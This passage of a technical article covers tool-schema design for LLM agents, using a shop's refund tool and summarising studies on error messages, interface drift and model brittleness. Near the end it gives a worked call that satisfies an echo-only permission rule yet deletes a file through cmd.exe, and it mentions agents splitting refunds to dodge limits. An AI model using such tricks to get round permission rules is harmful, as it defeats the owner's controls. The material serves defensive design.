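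Now the misspelled call fails, but a call that omits the amount still refunds everything. A full refund of a $900 order would pass the schema despite the $200 limit, because `maximum` applies only to a value in the call. The fifth change is to require an explicit value wherever a default would decide who sees something, who pays or who receives. `amount_cents` needs one, and so does `reason` if the shop charges damaged goods to the supplier, lost parcels to the courier and everything else to itself. Explicit values also help because a developer may later change a default, which can reverse the effect of an unchanged call.

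```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund all or part of one of this customer's orders to the original payment method. Call view_order first to see what the customer paid. This tool cannot issue store credit or refund delivery charges. Pass those requests to staff.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string", "description": "Order number, e.g. A-20417" },
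      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 20000 },
      "reason": { "type": "string",
                  "enum": ["damaged", "not_delivered", "returned", "other"] }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

OpenAI's strict mode, which makes the model's calls follow the schema reliably, requires both changes. It accepts only schemas that forbid undeclared fields and list every field as required. A developer can still make a field optional by allowing the value `null`, but doing so for an amount or a recipient would bring back the hidden default.

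The longer description follows Anthropic's current documentation, *Define tools*, which says detailed descriptions are by far the most important factor in how well a tool performs. It says to write at least three or four sentences, including when not to use the tool. Anthropic also lets developers attach sample calls to a definition, whereas OpenAI warns that examples may make reasoning models perform worse.

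### Return what the next step needs

After a refund, the agent has to tell the customer what happened, which takes a refund number and an amount. The provider's full response might also contain part of a card number, a risk score and a billing address. The sixth change declares a small result:

```json
"outputSchema": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "refund_id": { "type": "string", "description": "Number to give the customer" },
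    "refunded_cents": { "type": "integer" }
  },
  "required": ["refund_id", "refunded_cents"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Anthropic's guide offers another way to keep results short, a `response_format` argument that lets the model choose a "concise" or "detailed" result. In the guide's Slack example, the concise version takes 72 tokens and the detailed one 206. The difference is mostly identifiers, which the model needs only for follow-up calls, such as fetching the replies in a thread. This argument saves space but doesn't restrict access, since a hijacked agent can choose the detailed version. The handler should leave anything the agent must not see out of both formats.

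### Write errors that lead to a correction

The seventh change is to the text returned when a call fails, and it leaves the schema as it is. Ray and Goyal tested what that text should contain in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026). Two models planned moves in 50 small text games, and a program rejected any plan that included an impossible move. Each model had four attempts per game. With a bare rejection message, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B won 14 games and Llama-3.1-8B won 8. When the message also identified the rejected move and its position in the plan, they won 18 and 9. When it also listed up to twelve moves that were possible at that point, they won 36 and 29. Messages written in prose worked about as well as those with structured fields.

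In these games, the list of possible moves can include the winning one. The agent can't tell from a list of refund reasons which one is true, so the shop should expect more valid calls from this change, but not necessarily more correct ones.

The model also has to decide whether to correct the call, repeat it or stop. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, found that models often choose wrongly. After a temporary failure, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers restated each error in a new turn and added a sentence on what to do next, success after explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones on one benchmark, but there was no measurable difference on another. Adding the sentence to the tool result worked better than using a new turn when the program had the exact cause of the error.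 Their system had to infer the cause from the error text, but a handler often has the cause already and can include the right sentence in the original tool result.

For `refund_order`, the messages might look like this:

| What happened | Text returned to the model |
|---|---|
| The call gives "broken" as the reason | `reason` must be damaged, not_delivered, returned or other. Received: broken. No refund issued. |
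| The order isn't one of this customer's | This customer has no order A-20471. Recent orders: A-20417, A-20388. No refund issued. |
| The provider is busy | The payment provider is temporarily unavailable. No refund issued. Repeat the same call. |
| The provider never answered | The refund may have gone through. Do not repeat the call. Check with `view_order`. |
| The customer has reached the $150 limit | This customer has reached the refund limit. A different amount will not help. Pass the request to staff. |

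The second message should be the same whether order A-20471 belongs to somebody else or doesn't exist. Otherwise an attacker could use the tool to find valid order numbers. If a program detects only a failed connection, the third and fourth messages look similar, but Woo and colleagues point out that a timeout doesn't prove a payment failed. The handler can make retries safe by attaching a unique number to each refund, if the provider recognizes that number and doesn't pay twice.

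Caldeira recommends separating validation errors, which the model can fix, from business refusals, which it can't. The host should also limit the number of corrections and block any retry that repeats the same invalid arguments.

### What a stricter schema doesn't fix

*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) separated malformed tool calls from well-formed but unwise ones in a small controlled study. An agent had to diagnose faults in a simulated software system, using tools to search logs, read metrics, run tests and apply fixes. It saw the tools in one of three forms: prose documentation, JSON Schema, or JSON Schema with detailed validation errors. Sigdel and Baral generated all three from the same source, so that each contained the same rules. They ran eight tasks with limits of 3, 5, 8 and 12 steps and three random seeds. The table gives averages per run.

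| | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the tool's rules | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that didn't advance the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Share of tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Schemas reduced invalid calls by about a third, but unhelpful calls more than tripled. Together, these two kinds of mistake came to 6.32 per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas. The agent seems to have made about as many poor choices as before, and schemas only turned some of them into valid calls.

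The study used a single model with half a billion parameters, far smaller than a shop would deploy, and it never solved a task. A capable model already makes fewer format errors, so it may gain less from the schema. The detailed error messages had no effect here, unlike in Ray and Goyal's results, perhaps because such a small model can't use them. The handler still has to check whether a refund is justified, and large refunds still need an approver.

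### Merge steps, but not permissions

Separate tools for every step would force the agent to make many calls, so both companies recommend merging some tools, though they mean two different things by merging.

A developer can combine tools by joining steps that always happen together. Anthropic's guide replaces `list_users`, `list_events` and `create_event` with a single `schedule_event` tool that finds a free time and books it. The developer fixes the order of the steps, and the model can no longer perform them in other combinations. A developer can also group alternatives under one name. Anthropic's documentation advises replacing `create_pr`, `review_pr` and `merge_pr`, which handle proposed code changes, with one tool that has an `action` argument. This shortens the list the model has to choose from, but a rule based on the tool's name can no longer treat reviewing and merging differently.

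Combining steps can also make permissions harder to separate. OpenAI's example moves `mark_location()` into `query_location()` because the application always calls one after the other. Every lookup then also writes something, so the host can't offer the lookup alone.

The shop can get most of the benefit by merging only steps that need the same permission. Suppose a refund currently takes seven tools:

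| Before | After |
|---|---|
| `find_customer`, `list_orders`, `get_payment`, `get_past_refunds` | `view_order` |
| `create_refund`, `record_refund`, `email_receipt` | `refund_order` |

`view_order` gathers the information the agent needs to make a decision and changes nothing, so it can run without approval. The handler of `refund_order` issues the refund, records it and sends a receipt from a fixed template. It also rereads the order to check the owner and the amount, but doesn't pass that data to the model. The agent makes two calls instead of seven. It also can't skip recording a refund, although the handler still has to deal with a crash between issuing the refund and recording it.

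Merging the last two tools into one would save another call, but the agent would need permission to pay even to answer a question about an order. For the same reason, a company that wants to approve meetings before they enter a calendar should split `schedule_event` into a tool that finds times and one that books them. If nobody needs that control, the single tool is simpler.

### Test the tools with agents

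A developer can't tell from a definition alone how a model will use it. Anthropic's guide describes how the company tests its own tools:

1. Build a quick prototype and try it by hand.
2. Write realistic tasks, some needing dozens of calls, and give each an outcome that a program or another model can check.
3. Run an agent on each task in a simple loop, and have it write down its reasoning and feedback before each call.
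4. Record accuracy, running time, number of calls, tokens and errors.
5. Read the transcripts, revise the tools, and repeat.
6. Check the result on tasks that nobody used during the revisions.

A good task leaves the agent something to work out. In one of the guide's examples, a customer reports three charges for one purchase, and the agent must find the relevant logs and determine whether anyone else had the same problem. A weak version gives the agent the search terms. For the shop, "refund $18.50 on A-20417" is a weak task. In a better one, a customer can't remember which order the lamp was in and has already received $10 for it.

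Anthropic gives the transcripts to Claude Code, which rewrites the tools. On the held-out tasks, the rewritten internal tools for Slack and Asana outperformed versions that Anthropic's researchers had written. The guide shows charts for two sets of tools, and Anthropic both makes the model and chose the tasks. Anthropic also warns that an agent's feedback may omit the real problem, so developers should compare it with what the agent did.

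These measurements all reward finishing the task. A refund tool also needs tests in which the right outcome is no refund, such as a claim on a stranger's order, a second claim for the same lamp, or a message with hidden instructions. Without these tests, repeated revision could easily produce a tool that scores higher because it refuses fewer requests.

### Trial and error in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent*, an April 2026 post by Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team, describes several tools that needed more than one attempt. To let the model ask users structured questions, the team first added a list of questions to an existing tool that presents a plan for approval. This confused the model, because one call contained both a plan and questions whose answers might change that plan. Next, the team told the model to write its questions in a special text format that the program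 could turn into a menu. The model usually did so, but sometimes added sentences, left out options or dropped the format.

The third version was a separate tool, `AskUserQuestion`, which displays the questions and pauses the agent until the user answers. The model called it readily and its output worked well. The first version had combined two jobs in one call, and the second had relied on text that no schema could check.

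The task-tracking tool helped early models but hindered later ones. Early models lost track of long jobs, so the team gave them `TodoWrite`, a checklist tool, and inserted a reminder every five turns. Later models stuck to the list because of the reminders, even when the plan should have changed. They were also better at dividing work among sub-agents, but a simple checklist couldn't coordinate that work. The team replaced `TodoWrite` with a `Task` tool, which lets tasks depend on each other and agents share updates.

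The team also removed a search system that selected pieces of code and gave them to the model before each response. The system had to be set up in advance and could break in unfamiliar environments. The model now searches the files itself with a `Grep` tool.

Claude Code has about 20 tools, and the team adds new ones reluctantly. When users asked how Claude Code itself worked, the team created a sub-agent that searches the documentation and returns only the answer, rather than adding a documentation tool to the main list.

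The post contains no measurements, so it's hard to say how much each change helped. Shihipar calls tool design as much an art as a science. Still, the history is a good reason to make tools easy to replace, because the team couldn't have predicted which ones later models would outgrow.

### Leave out what is likely to change

Following Parnas, the shop should keep the tool definition free of any decision it may want to reverse, most obviously the storage layout. An argument such as `refunds_table` or `row_id` would tie every call to the current database.

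The provider's name and codes should also stay hidden. If the provider changed, the name `stripe_refund` would be misleading, and permission rules would still refer to it. If the provider represents damage as code 14, the handler should translate "damaged" into 14. Results should hide these provider details too, because prompts and scripts can come to depend on any field a tool returns.

The model has to use some identifiers, and Anthropic's documentation recommends stable, meaningful ones. The order number is a good choice because customers already have it on their receipts, so the shop has to preserve it anyway. A payment number belongs to the payment provider and may stop working if the shop changes providers. Anthropic's 2025 guide reports that replacing long random codes with descriptive names, or even simple numbers, made Claude noticeably more accurate at retrieving information.

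Spending limits can go in the tool's schema or its handler. A limit in the schema is visible to the model before it calls the tool, but changing the limit means changing the tool's definition. The $200 ceiling rarely changes, so it can stay in the schema, while the $150 allowance remains in the handler.

`refund_order` still assumes a single currency. The handler could take the currency from the order, and `view_order` could show it to the model. That would work for euros, but `amount_cents` won't suit yen, which have no cents in everyday use. Designing for every currency now would complicate a tool that may never need more than one.

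### Signs that a tool is too narrow

A tool can also be so narrow that it gets in the way, and the shop's logs will usually show it.

If the shop has `refund_damaged_order`, `refund_late_order` and `refund_returned_order`, all with the same arguments and limits, the model has to choose between three tools just to give the reason for a refund. A single refund tool with an `enum` argument for the reason is better. A separate tool for late deliveries would be justified if they needed a manager's approval and the others didn't. Merging the tools means retiring the old ones, which agents may still depend on.

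If the agent always calls `get_payment_id` and then copies the result into the next call, the model adds only the risk of a copying error. The second tool's handler should look up the ID itself. If the model sometimes decides to stop after reading the first result, the two calls should stay separate.

The shop can detect refused legitimate tasks by counting how often the agent hands a refund to staff and how often staff approve it unchanged. If staff approve nearly all refunds just above the limit, the limit is probably too low. Workarounds, such as splitting a $240 refund into two calls or suddenly using the reason "other" more often, are another clue.

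In each case the shop should widen only the part that causes the trouble, rather than give the agent `run_sql`. If many "other" refunds are for wrong items, the shop should add the value "wrong_item". To handle requests for store credit, it should add a separate `issue_store_credit` tool, because it may want different limits and approvals for store credit.

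## What happens to an agent when its tools change?

Adding "wrong_item" to the refund tool's list of reasons takes one line in the schema, while moving store credit into its own tool requires a new name, description and handler. By the time the shop makes either change, its agent may have used the old definitions for months, and staff will have built other things that depend on them.

*Interface drift* is change in a tool's name, description, schema or neighbouring tools after agents have come to depend on it. A conventional program keeps working until its calls become invalid. A language model reads the current definitions before it writes a call, so it can often handle a renamed argument that would break a program. But new descriptions and neighbouring tools can also change the model's behaviour, even when every old call would still work.

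### What depends on a tool definition

Suppose the shop renames `refund_order` to `issue_refund`, renames its `amount_cents` argument to `refund_cents`, and adds `issue_store_credit` beside it. Six kinds of things may now be out of date:

| What depends on the tool | Example | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The model's working plan | "Next, refund $18.50 with `refund_order`" | The old plan stays in the conversation, next to the new definitions |
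| The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions | "Call `view_order` before `refund_order`" | The instruction names a missing tool and doesn't mention store credit |
| Saved skills and memories | A script that refunds a list of orders | The script fails, or runs with a different effect |
| Permission rules | "Allow `refund_order` up to $18.50" | The rule matches no call |
| Tests | A check that the agent called `refund_order` once | The test fails even if the agent did the right thing |
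| The weights of a model trained on the tool | A habit of writing `refund_order` calls | The habit lasts until somebody retrains the model |

Renaming a tool from `refund_order` to `issue_refund` is easy to notice, because the next call to the old name produces an error. A system like Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so refunds would stop. A host that only lists forbidden calls would let `issue_refund` through even if the list bans `refund_order`, so the agent could issue refunds it isn't authorized to make.

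Skills that an agent has saved can become outdated when its tools change. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes how agents store code libraries, tool definitions and plan templates, then run them directly instead of working out the steps again. This avoids fresh mistakes, but the model also skips the step where it would have read the changed definition. Notes in plain language can contradict the new definition. If the agent once saved "refund amounts go in `amount_cents`", that note may enter the context alongside a definition that says otherwise, and the model has to decide which to follow. Du warns that stale recall can be worse than no recall. This is plausible, but it comes from a general survey of agent memory rather than a measurement of how outdated tool memories affect agents.

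### How often tools change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the tools in 9,273 published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and deprecated another 22.1%. These figures cover each server's whole history, however long, so they aren't annual rates.

In the published packages, the most common changes were rewritten tool descriptions and new tools. On Smithery, a platform that hosts MCP servers remotely, developers more often rewrote an argument's description or added an optional argument. All of these changes normally leave old calls valid. Over time, the servers also gained tools and arguments, and their descriptions got longer.

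Remote servers can disappear altogether. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 servers on Smithery every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

A much larger study, *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), examined the official public MCP registry, where developers publish servers under a fixed name. A snapshot from August 2026 contained 8,900 servers with more than one version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that every identifier stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. Half of the servers that changed had done so on the day they first appeared.

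The figure for silent changes overstates the danger because it includes any rewrite of a server's description, even a corrected typo. Such rewrites occurred in 36.4% of the servers. The 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their name but moved to a different network host are more worrying. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine migrations, but the protocol doesn't notify clients that have already installed the server, and the registry offers no way to distinguish a migration from a takeover.

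Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious security finding in an automated scan of their code, though a manual check confirmed only 56% of a sample of the scan's findings. Kraishan suggests that careless maintenance may explain both the changes and the findings.

None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, so a server could count as unchanged in the census after replacing every argument of every tool, or as changed when its tools had stayed the same. Liu and colleagues did compare tool definitions, by running the servers' code, but only for public packages that they could still install. Neither study covers tools that a company writes for its own agent, as the shop does.

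### Changes that leave old calls valid

Many old server versions no longer run, so Liu and colleagues created new versions to test how changes affect agents. They started with 123 working servers and 1,272 tools, and had Claude Opus 4.5 edit the code over several rounds, making one kind of change per round. They derived eleven kinds of change from the histories they had collected. Four affect whole tools, for example by adding or replacing one. Four affect arguments, for example by adding an optional argument or tightening a limit. The other three only rewrite descriptions. The editing model had to preserve the original functions, and a second model generated test cases to check that the edited tools worked.

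Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks on the original servers and on the servers after three and five rounds of changes. In a typical task, the agent had about 26 tools and needed to make about four calls. Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, graded each run from 1 to 10 on how well it fulfilled the task. The table shows six of the twelve models.

| Model | Original | Three rounds | Five rounds | Overall change |
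|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 lost far fewer points than the two other models that started at almost the same level. Its 0.38-point drop is about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations. Llama's score stayed steady, but it was also low on the original servers, so this isn't a sign of robustness.

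Adding a tool had the worst estimated effect, a loss of 0.96 points. The loss was 0.90 for adding a tool and revising the descriptions of related ones, 0.81 for updating a tool's description, and only 0.13 for removing a tool. Removing arguments and replacing a tool each produced tiny gains. These estimates are rough because, when a server went through several kinds of change, Liu and colleagues divided the total effect equally among them.

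The pattern makes sense because a model compares all the tools it is offered. One more plausible option can lead it to take a different route, whereas a conventional program would keep calling the old tools as before. A new description can redirect the model more directly by suggesting an extra step. Removing a tool leaves the model fewer options to mix up. Removal was also less disruptive in this experiment because the editing model had to move the tool's essential function into another tool. If the shop deleted `refund_order` without a replacement, the agent could no longer issue refunds.

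One task shows how an accurate new description can cause a failure. A user asked the agent to find morning high-speed trains from Beijing to Shanghai and add them to a travel list. The tool `get-tickets` accepted either a station's name or its code. With the original definition, the agent called it directly, received all the trains between the two cities and got a perfect score. The new definition added optional price limits and mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. With this definition, the agent looked up the codes first, then searched only between one station in each city. It missed the trains from the other stations, and its score fell to 5. Every call was valid, so neither a validator nor an error log would have caught the failure.

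The errors across the benchmark fit this example. Planning errors, such as skipping a step or stopping too early, and reasoning errors, such as misreading a result, each rose by about 35%. Invalid calls and calls to unsuitable tools did not increase significantly. When a model writes a call, it has the current schema in its context and can copy the new argument names. Schemas don't specify which tools a task needs, in what order to use them, or when the results are complete. The model has to infer this from all the tool descriptions together, so a change to one description can affect the whole plan.

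The experiment differs somewhat from deployment because every run began with an empty history and the current tool definitions, so no agent had an outdated plan, prompt or saved skill. The drops in performance show that a changed set of tools can be harder to use even for an agent that had never encountered the old one. An agent with outdated instructions might do worse.

The choice of tasks may also exaggerate the fall. Liu and colleagues kept only tasks that had passed trial runs on the original servers, which gave those servers an advantage over any other version.

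Their check on real software raises the same concern. They ran 86 tasks on 50 real past versions and compared the scores with those on current versions:

| Model | Current versions | Past versions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.56 | 6.63 | −12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.33 | 6.47 | −11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.40 | 7.10 | −4.1% |

The differences are close to those in the main experiment, and Liu and colleagues treat them as confirmation. But here the agents did worse on the older versions, which should have been easier if updates themselves made tools harder to use. A more likely explanation is that the tasks were designed around the current versions, and agents do worse when the tools don't match the tasks. Changing tools can therefore still hurt performance, but that doesn't mean every update makes a server worse.

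Changes to the agent itself recovered part of the loss. On the servers after five rounds, GPT-5.4 rose from 6.24 to 6.52 with a separate planning step, to 6.60 when it reflected on its mistakes, and to 6.71 with a memory of earlier workflows. These additions might also help on unchanged servers, so the gains don't show that the agent adapts better.

### Similar tools, renamed arguments and a repair step

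A smaller experiment isolates the kinds of change more cleanly. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, altered what the model is shown of a tool while keeping its function the same. They studied three kinds of drift:

- In *description drift*, the description contains examples with outdated argument names.
- In *schema drift*, the arguments have new names but the same meaning.
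- In *candidate-set drift*, the model also sees distractors, which are extra tools with similar descriptions.

They tested their main model, a small open model called Qwen3.5-9B, on 300 tasks from DICE-Bench, in which the details needed for one tool call are scattered through a conversation among several people. This table gives its accuracy in percent for each kind of drift, before and after an automatic repair step.

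| Change | Before | After the change | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 76.0 | 74.7 | 81.3 |
| Schema only | 76.7 | 76.0 | 83.0 |
| One similar tool added | 75.7 | 71.0 | 81.7 |
| All three | 76.3 | 71.3 | 81.3 |

The added tool accounts for nearly all of the damage, which agrees with MCPEvol-Bench. However, each of these tasks originally had only one tool, so adding a second made the agent choose between tools for the first time. That is a bigger change than adding a tenth tool to the shop's nine.

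Changing the tool descriptions barely mattered in this test, unlike in the other study, probably because the tasks differ. Each DICE-Bench task here needs one call, so a new description can't disrupt a longer plan as it did for the train tickets.

The repair step doesn't retrain the model. It works as follows:

1. A validator compares the model's call with the current definition. It checks the tool's name, the required fields and the structure of the arguments.
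2. If the call passes, the repair step does nothing.
3. If the model named no tool, the system asks it to choose again from the visible ones.
4. The system then sends the model the task, a compact version of the definition, the faulty call and a list of the errors. Where the model's provider allows it, the system also forces the new call to use the selected tool.
5. The model gets one attempt at the repair.

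On the main DICE-Bench run, repair raised accuracy after drift from 71.7% to 81.3%. On the second benchmark, 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard with heavier changes and three distractors, it raised accuracy from 58.0% to 80.5%. Among tasks the model could previously solve, the changes broke 22 on the first benchmark and 45 on the second. Repair recovered 19 of the 22 and 33 of the 45, and it broke none of the calls that were still correct.

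The specific error list accounted for most of the improvement. In separate runs, repeating the original request brought accuracy to only 72.7% and 61.0%. Telling the model that the call was invalid and listing the available tools brought it to 75.3% and 62.5%. Repair used about 33% more tokens than the first calls alone on DICE-Bench and 47% more on the other benchmark. It also fixed some tasks that the model had failed before the tools changed, so accuracy after repair can exceed accuracy before the change.

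An outdated call can be repaired only if the validator rejects it. If the shop's agent still sends `amount_cents` after the rename to `refund_cents`, only a strict schema will catch the error. The validator also can't help if the agent issues store credit when the customer asked for money, because that call is well formed. Such valid but wrong calls were rare among the tasks that drift broke, with two of 22 on the first benchmark and none of 45 on the second. Among all the tasks the model got wrong after the changes, 22 of 85 wrong answers passed validation on the first benchmark and 11 of 84 on the second.

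The results also vary by model. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger model from the same family, improved from 63.5% to 84.5% on the second benchmark. Llama-4-Scout improved only from 63.5% to 66.5%, because it often left out the tool's name, even when asked again. GPT-4o-mini lost little, scoring 86.5% before the changes and 84.0% after them. Repair raised its score to 86.0%, a gain too small to be statistically reliable. These models are small or old, so the results are weak evidence of how much a current frontier model would lose.

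Chattopadhyay and colleagues also invented the changes. To check how realistic these were, they compared them with 11 changelog entries from Notion, a workspace app, and Stripe, a payment company. Six entries matched the invented description or schema changes, three resembled the added tools, and two were larger restructurings that the study didn't cover.

### Does training on one interface make an agent brittle?

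A company that runs many similar tasks may train a small model to do them, since it costs less to run than a large one. If the shop trained a model on `refund_order`, the tool's name and format would affect the model's weights. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the tools change after such training in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*.

They used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as cleaning a knife and putting it in a drawer, and trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B to complete these tasks with 13 tools. They then tested the trained models on three versions of the interface. To walk to a drawer, for example, the agent had to write:

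| Version | Valid call |
|---|---|
| The 13 original tools | `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` |
| The same 13 tools, renamed | `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")` |
| The tools merged into 5 | `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` |

The merged version resembles `manage_order`, with an `action` argument that selects the operation. All three versions allow the same actions in the simulated house.

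Kim and colleagues also varied how much help the agent received, both in training and in testing. In the *sparse* setting, each tool had a one-line description. In the *rich* setting, the descriptions explained when each tool would work, and at every step the agent received a list of the tools it could currently use and was told what object it was carrying. The next table gives the percentage of tasks the 7B model completed. GRPO and GiGPO are reinforcement-learning methods. GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit for the outcome, while GiGPO also assesses the steps individually.

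| Training | Information | Original 13 | Renamed 13 | Merged 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sparse | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| GRPO | Sparse | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| GiGPO | Sparse | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| None | Rich | 29.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | Rich | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
| GiGPO | Rich | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

Training on one interface can make these models brittle. The model trained with GRPO and sparse information did worse on the merged tools than the same model untrained. The GiGPO model did very well on the original tools but lost more than half of its successes when the tools changed. A team that tested only on the original tools would not have detected this brittleness.

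Renaming alone did much less damage to the 7B model. But in one test of the 3B model, after GRPO training with sparse information, renaming cut the success rate from 56.0% to 19.7%. So a rename isn't always safe, even when the structure of the tools stays the same.

After sparse GiGPO training, the 7B model did more than repeat the calls it had learned. It sometimes wrote `GoToLocation("shelf 1")` or `GoToDiningTable("diningtable 1")`, using tool names that existed in neither the old interface nor the new one. On the merged tools, 81.2% of its calls had an invalid format. With rich information, only 4.3% did, but about a third of the correctly formatted calls attempted an action that was impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a place where the agent wasn't standing. The success rate therefore still fell by 17 points. In MCPEvol-Bench, by contrast, changes caused few syntax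 errors. The larger, general-purpose models in that benchmark had no special training on the servers' original tools that would bias them toward the old calls.

Rich information clearly helped, but it isn't clear which part of it mattered most. In an intermediate setting, the model had one-line descriptions and the list of usable tools. On the merged tools, this setting worked better than the rich one after GRPO training (63.6% against 53.0%) but much worse after GiGPO training (37.8% against 69.6%). The list also came from the simulator, which can always determine what is possible. A real shop's host could compile a similar list for refunds only if somebody wrote the rules for it.

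Adding better descriptions after training is a weak substitute for training with them. When Kim and colleagues trained the 7B model with sparse information and added the rich information only during testing, it completed 55.4% of tasks on the original tools after GRPO training and 82.2% after GiGPO training. Models that had the rich information throughout completed 77.9% and 86.9%, respectively.

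Kim and colleagues found a similar drop in WebShop, a simulated online store, where one model trained with sparse information fell from 54.7% to 33.5% after a change of tools. They limit their conclusions to small and medium-sized open models trained for a specific workflow. Large commercial models learn from far more varied tools, and the study doesn't show whether training makes them brittle in the same way. But the result is relevant to the small models that researchers have trained to prefer less privileged tools. Unless their training included varied interfaces, that preference needs retesting whenever the tools change.

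### Code that still runs but gives the wrong result

Saved scripts can fail less noticeably than any of these models. The shop's script for a damaged delivery refunds an order only if `refunded_cents` is zero. Suppose a new version of `view_order` leaves out refunds that haven't yet reached the customer's account. The field's name and type are the same, so the script runs without an error, but it refunds some customers twice unless the refund handler's own running total prevents it.

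The obvious remedy is to have a model update the script and then test it. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how often such tests accept a bad repair. Their 73 tasks came from 60 documented changes in Python, the JavaScript runtime Node.js and the database SQLite. Each task had a small program that worked on the old version, and a model had to make it meet the same requirement on the new one. In one case, a newer version of Python's `sum()` gave a more accurate result, which no longer matched the totals stored in a ledger.

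In the first stage, the models built their repairs from a fixed set of code fragments, so Chen and colleagues could run every possible repair and identify the wrong ones. A test on typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Chen and colleagues then added one *edge input*, an unusual case written from the release note to exercise the documented change. With it, the test accepted 6.5% of the wrong repairs without rejecting any more correct ones.

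These percentages count all the wrong repairs on the menu, including many that no model would choose. In a later stage, models wrote complete programs. Of gpt-oss-20b's wrong programs that ran without errors on typical inputs, the test accepted 51.7% without the edge input and 11.4% with it. For GPT-5.6-luna, a commercial model, the share fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%. GPT-5.6-luna produced few wrong programs, so its figures are uncertain, but its mistakes seem to have been harder to detect.

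A model can also write the edge inputs. GPT-5.6-luna wrote up to three per task from the release note, without seeing the program. Adding these to the typical inputs reduced the share of wrong repairs accepted to 7.0%, nearly as low as with the researchers' own input. The model was less reliable at identifying which old results still had to hold. When Chen and colleagues kept only the inputs that the model marked as still requiring the old result, the share rose to 15.7%. The model had wrongly excluded many of the inputs that revealed the change. Models that wrote tests for their own repairs released fewer wrong ones, but the improvement wasn't statistically reliable.

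A typical test of the shop's script would use an order with no refunds, and the faulty script would pass. An order with a pending refund would expose the error, but somebody has to know that the meaning of `refunded_cents` changed to think of that test. Chen and colleagues had official documentation for every change they studied, whereas the public MCP registry keeps no record of changes to tool definitions.

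## Can an update that breaks nothing widen what an agent may do?

An update can keep every old call working and still expand what the agent may do. One example is version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, an MCP server that lets an agent run commands and edit files on a user's computer. In version 0.1.34, the `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit, and its schema rejected any other field. Version 0.1.35 added an optional `shell` argument, which could be any string. The release notes, *DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*, present this as a convenience for people who switch between PowerShell and Command Prompt on Windows.

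As Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, point out, a rule about `command` that somebody wrote for one interpreter no longer determines what may run once the agent can choose the interpreter. Suppose a user lets the agent run only `echo` followed by text in single quotes, which is harmless in the Unix shell bash. This call satisfies the rule:

```
execute_command(command="echo 'x & del orders.csv & rem '", shell="cmd.exe")
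```

Bash would print the quoted text, but Command Prompt would delete `orders.csv` because it doesn't treat single quotes as quotation marks. The update adds little risk for a user who had set no rule on commands, because an unrestricted shell can already start another shell.

The same release replaced several tools for blocking commands and folders with a single settings tool. If a permission rule checks only the tool's name, letting the agent change its default shell now also lets it unblock dangerous commands.

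### Compatibility and authority are separate questions

Let *V*(*S*) be the set of calls that a schema *S* accepts. An update from *S* to *S′* is backward-compatible if

*V*(*S*) ⊆ *V*(*S′*)

To find out whether the update widens the agent's authority, take only the authority-bearing arguments, *K*, and let π(*S*) be the set of value combinations they can have in accepted calls. The update doesn't widen anything if

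π(*S′*) ⊆ π(*S*)

The second inclusion is the reverse of the first, so an update can satisfy either one without the other. In Desktop Commander 0.1.34, `shell` was always absent. Version 0.1.35 allowed `shell` to be absent or any string, so the first inclusion holds and the second fails.

Here is how some possible changes to the shop's refund tool come out:

| Change to `refund_order` | Do all old calls stay valid? | Does it widen authority? |
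|---|---|---|
| Reword the description | Yes | No |
| Add an optional note for the receipt | Yes | No, if the note is only text |
| Add an optional `destination_account` | Yes | Yes |
| Make `amount_cents` optional | Yes | Yes, because the server may now choose the amount |
| Lower the maximum refund | No | No |
| Add a required `destination_account` | No | Yes |

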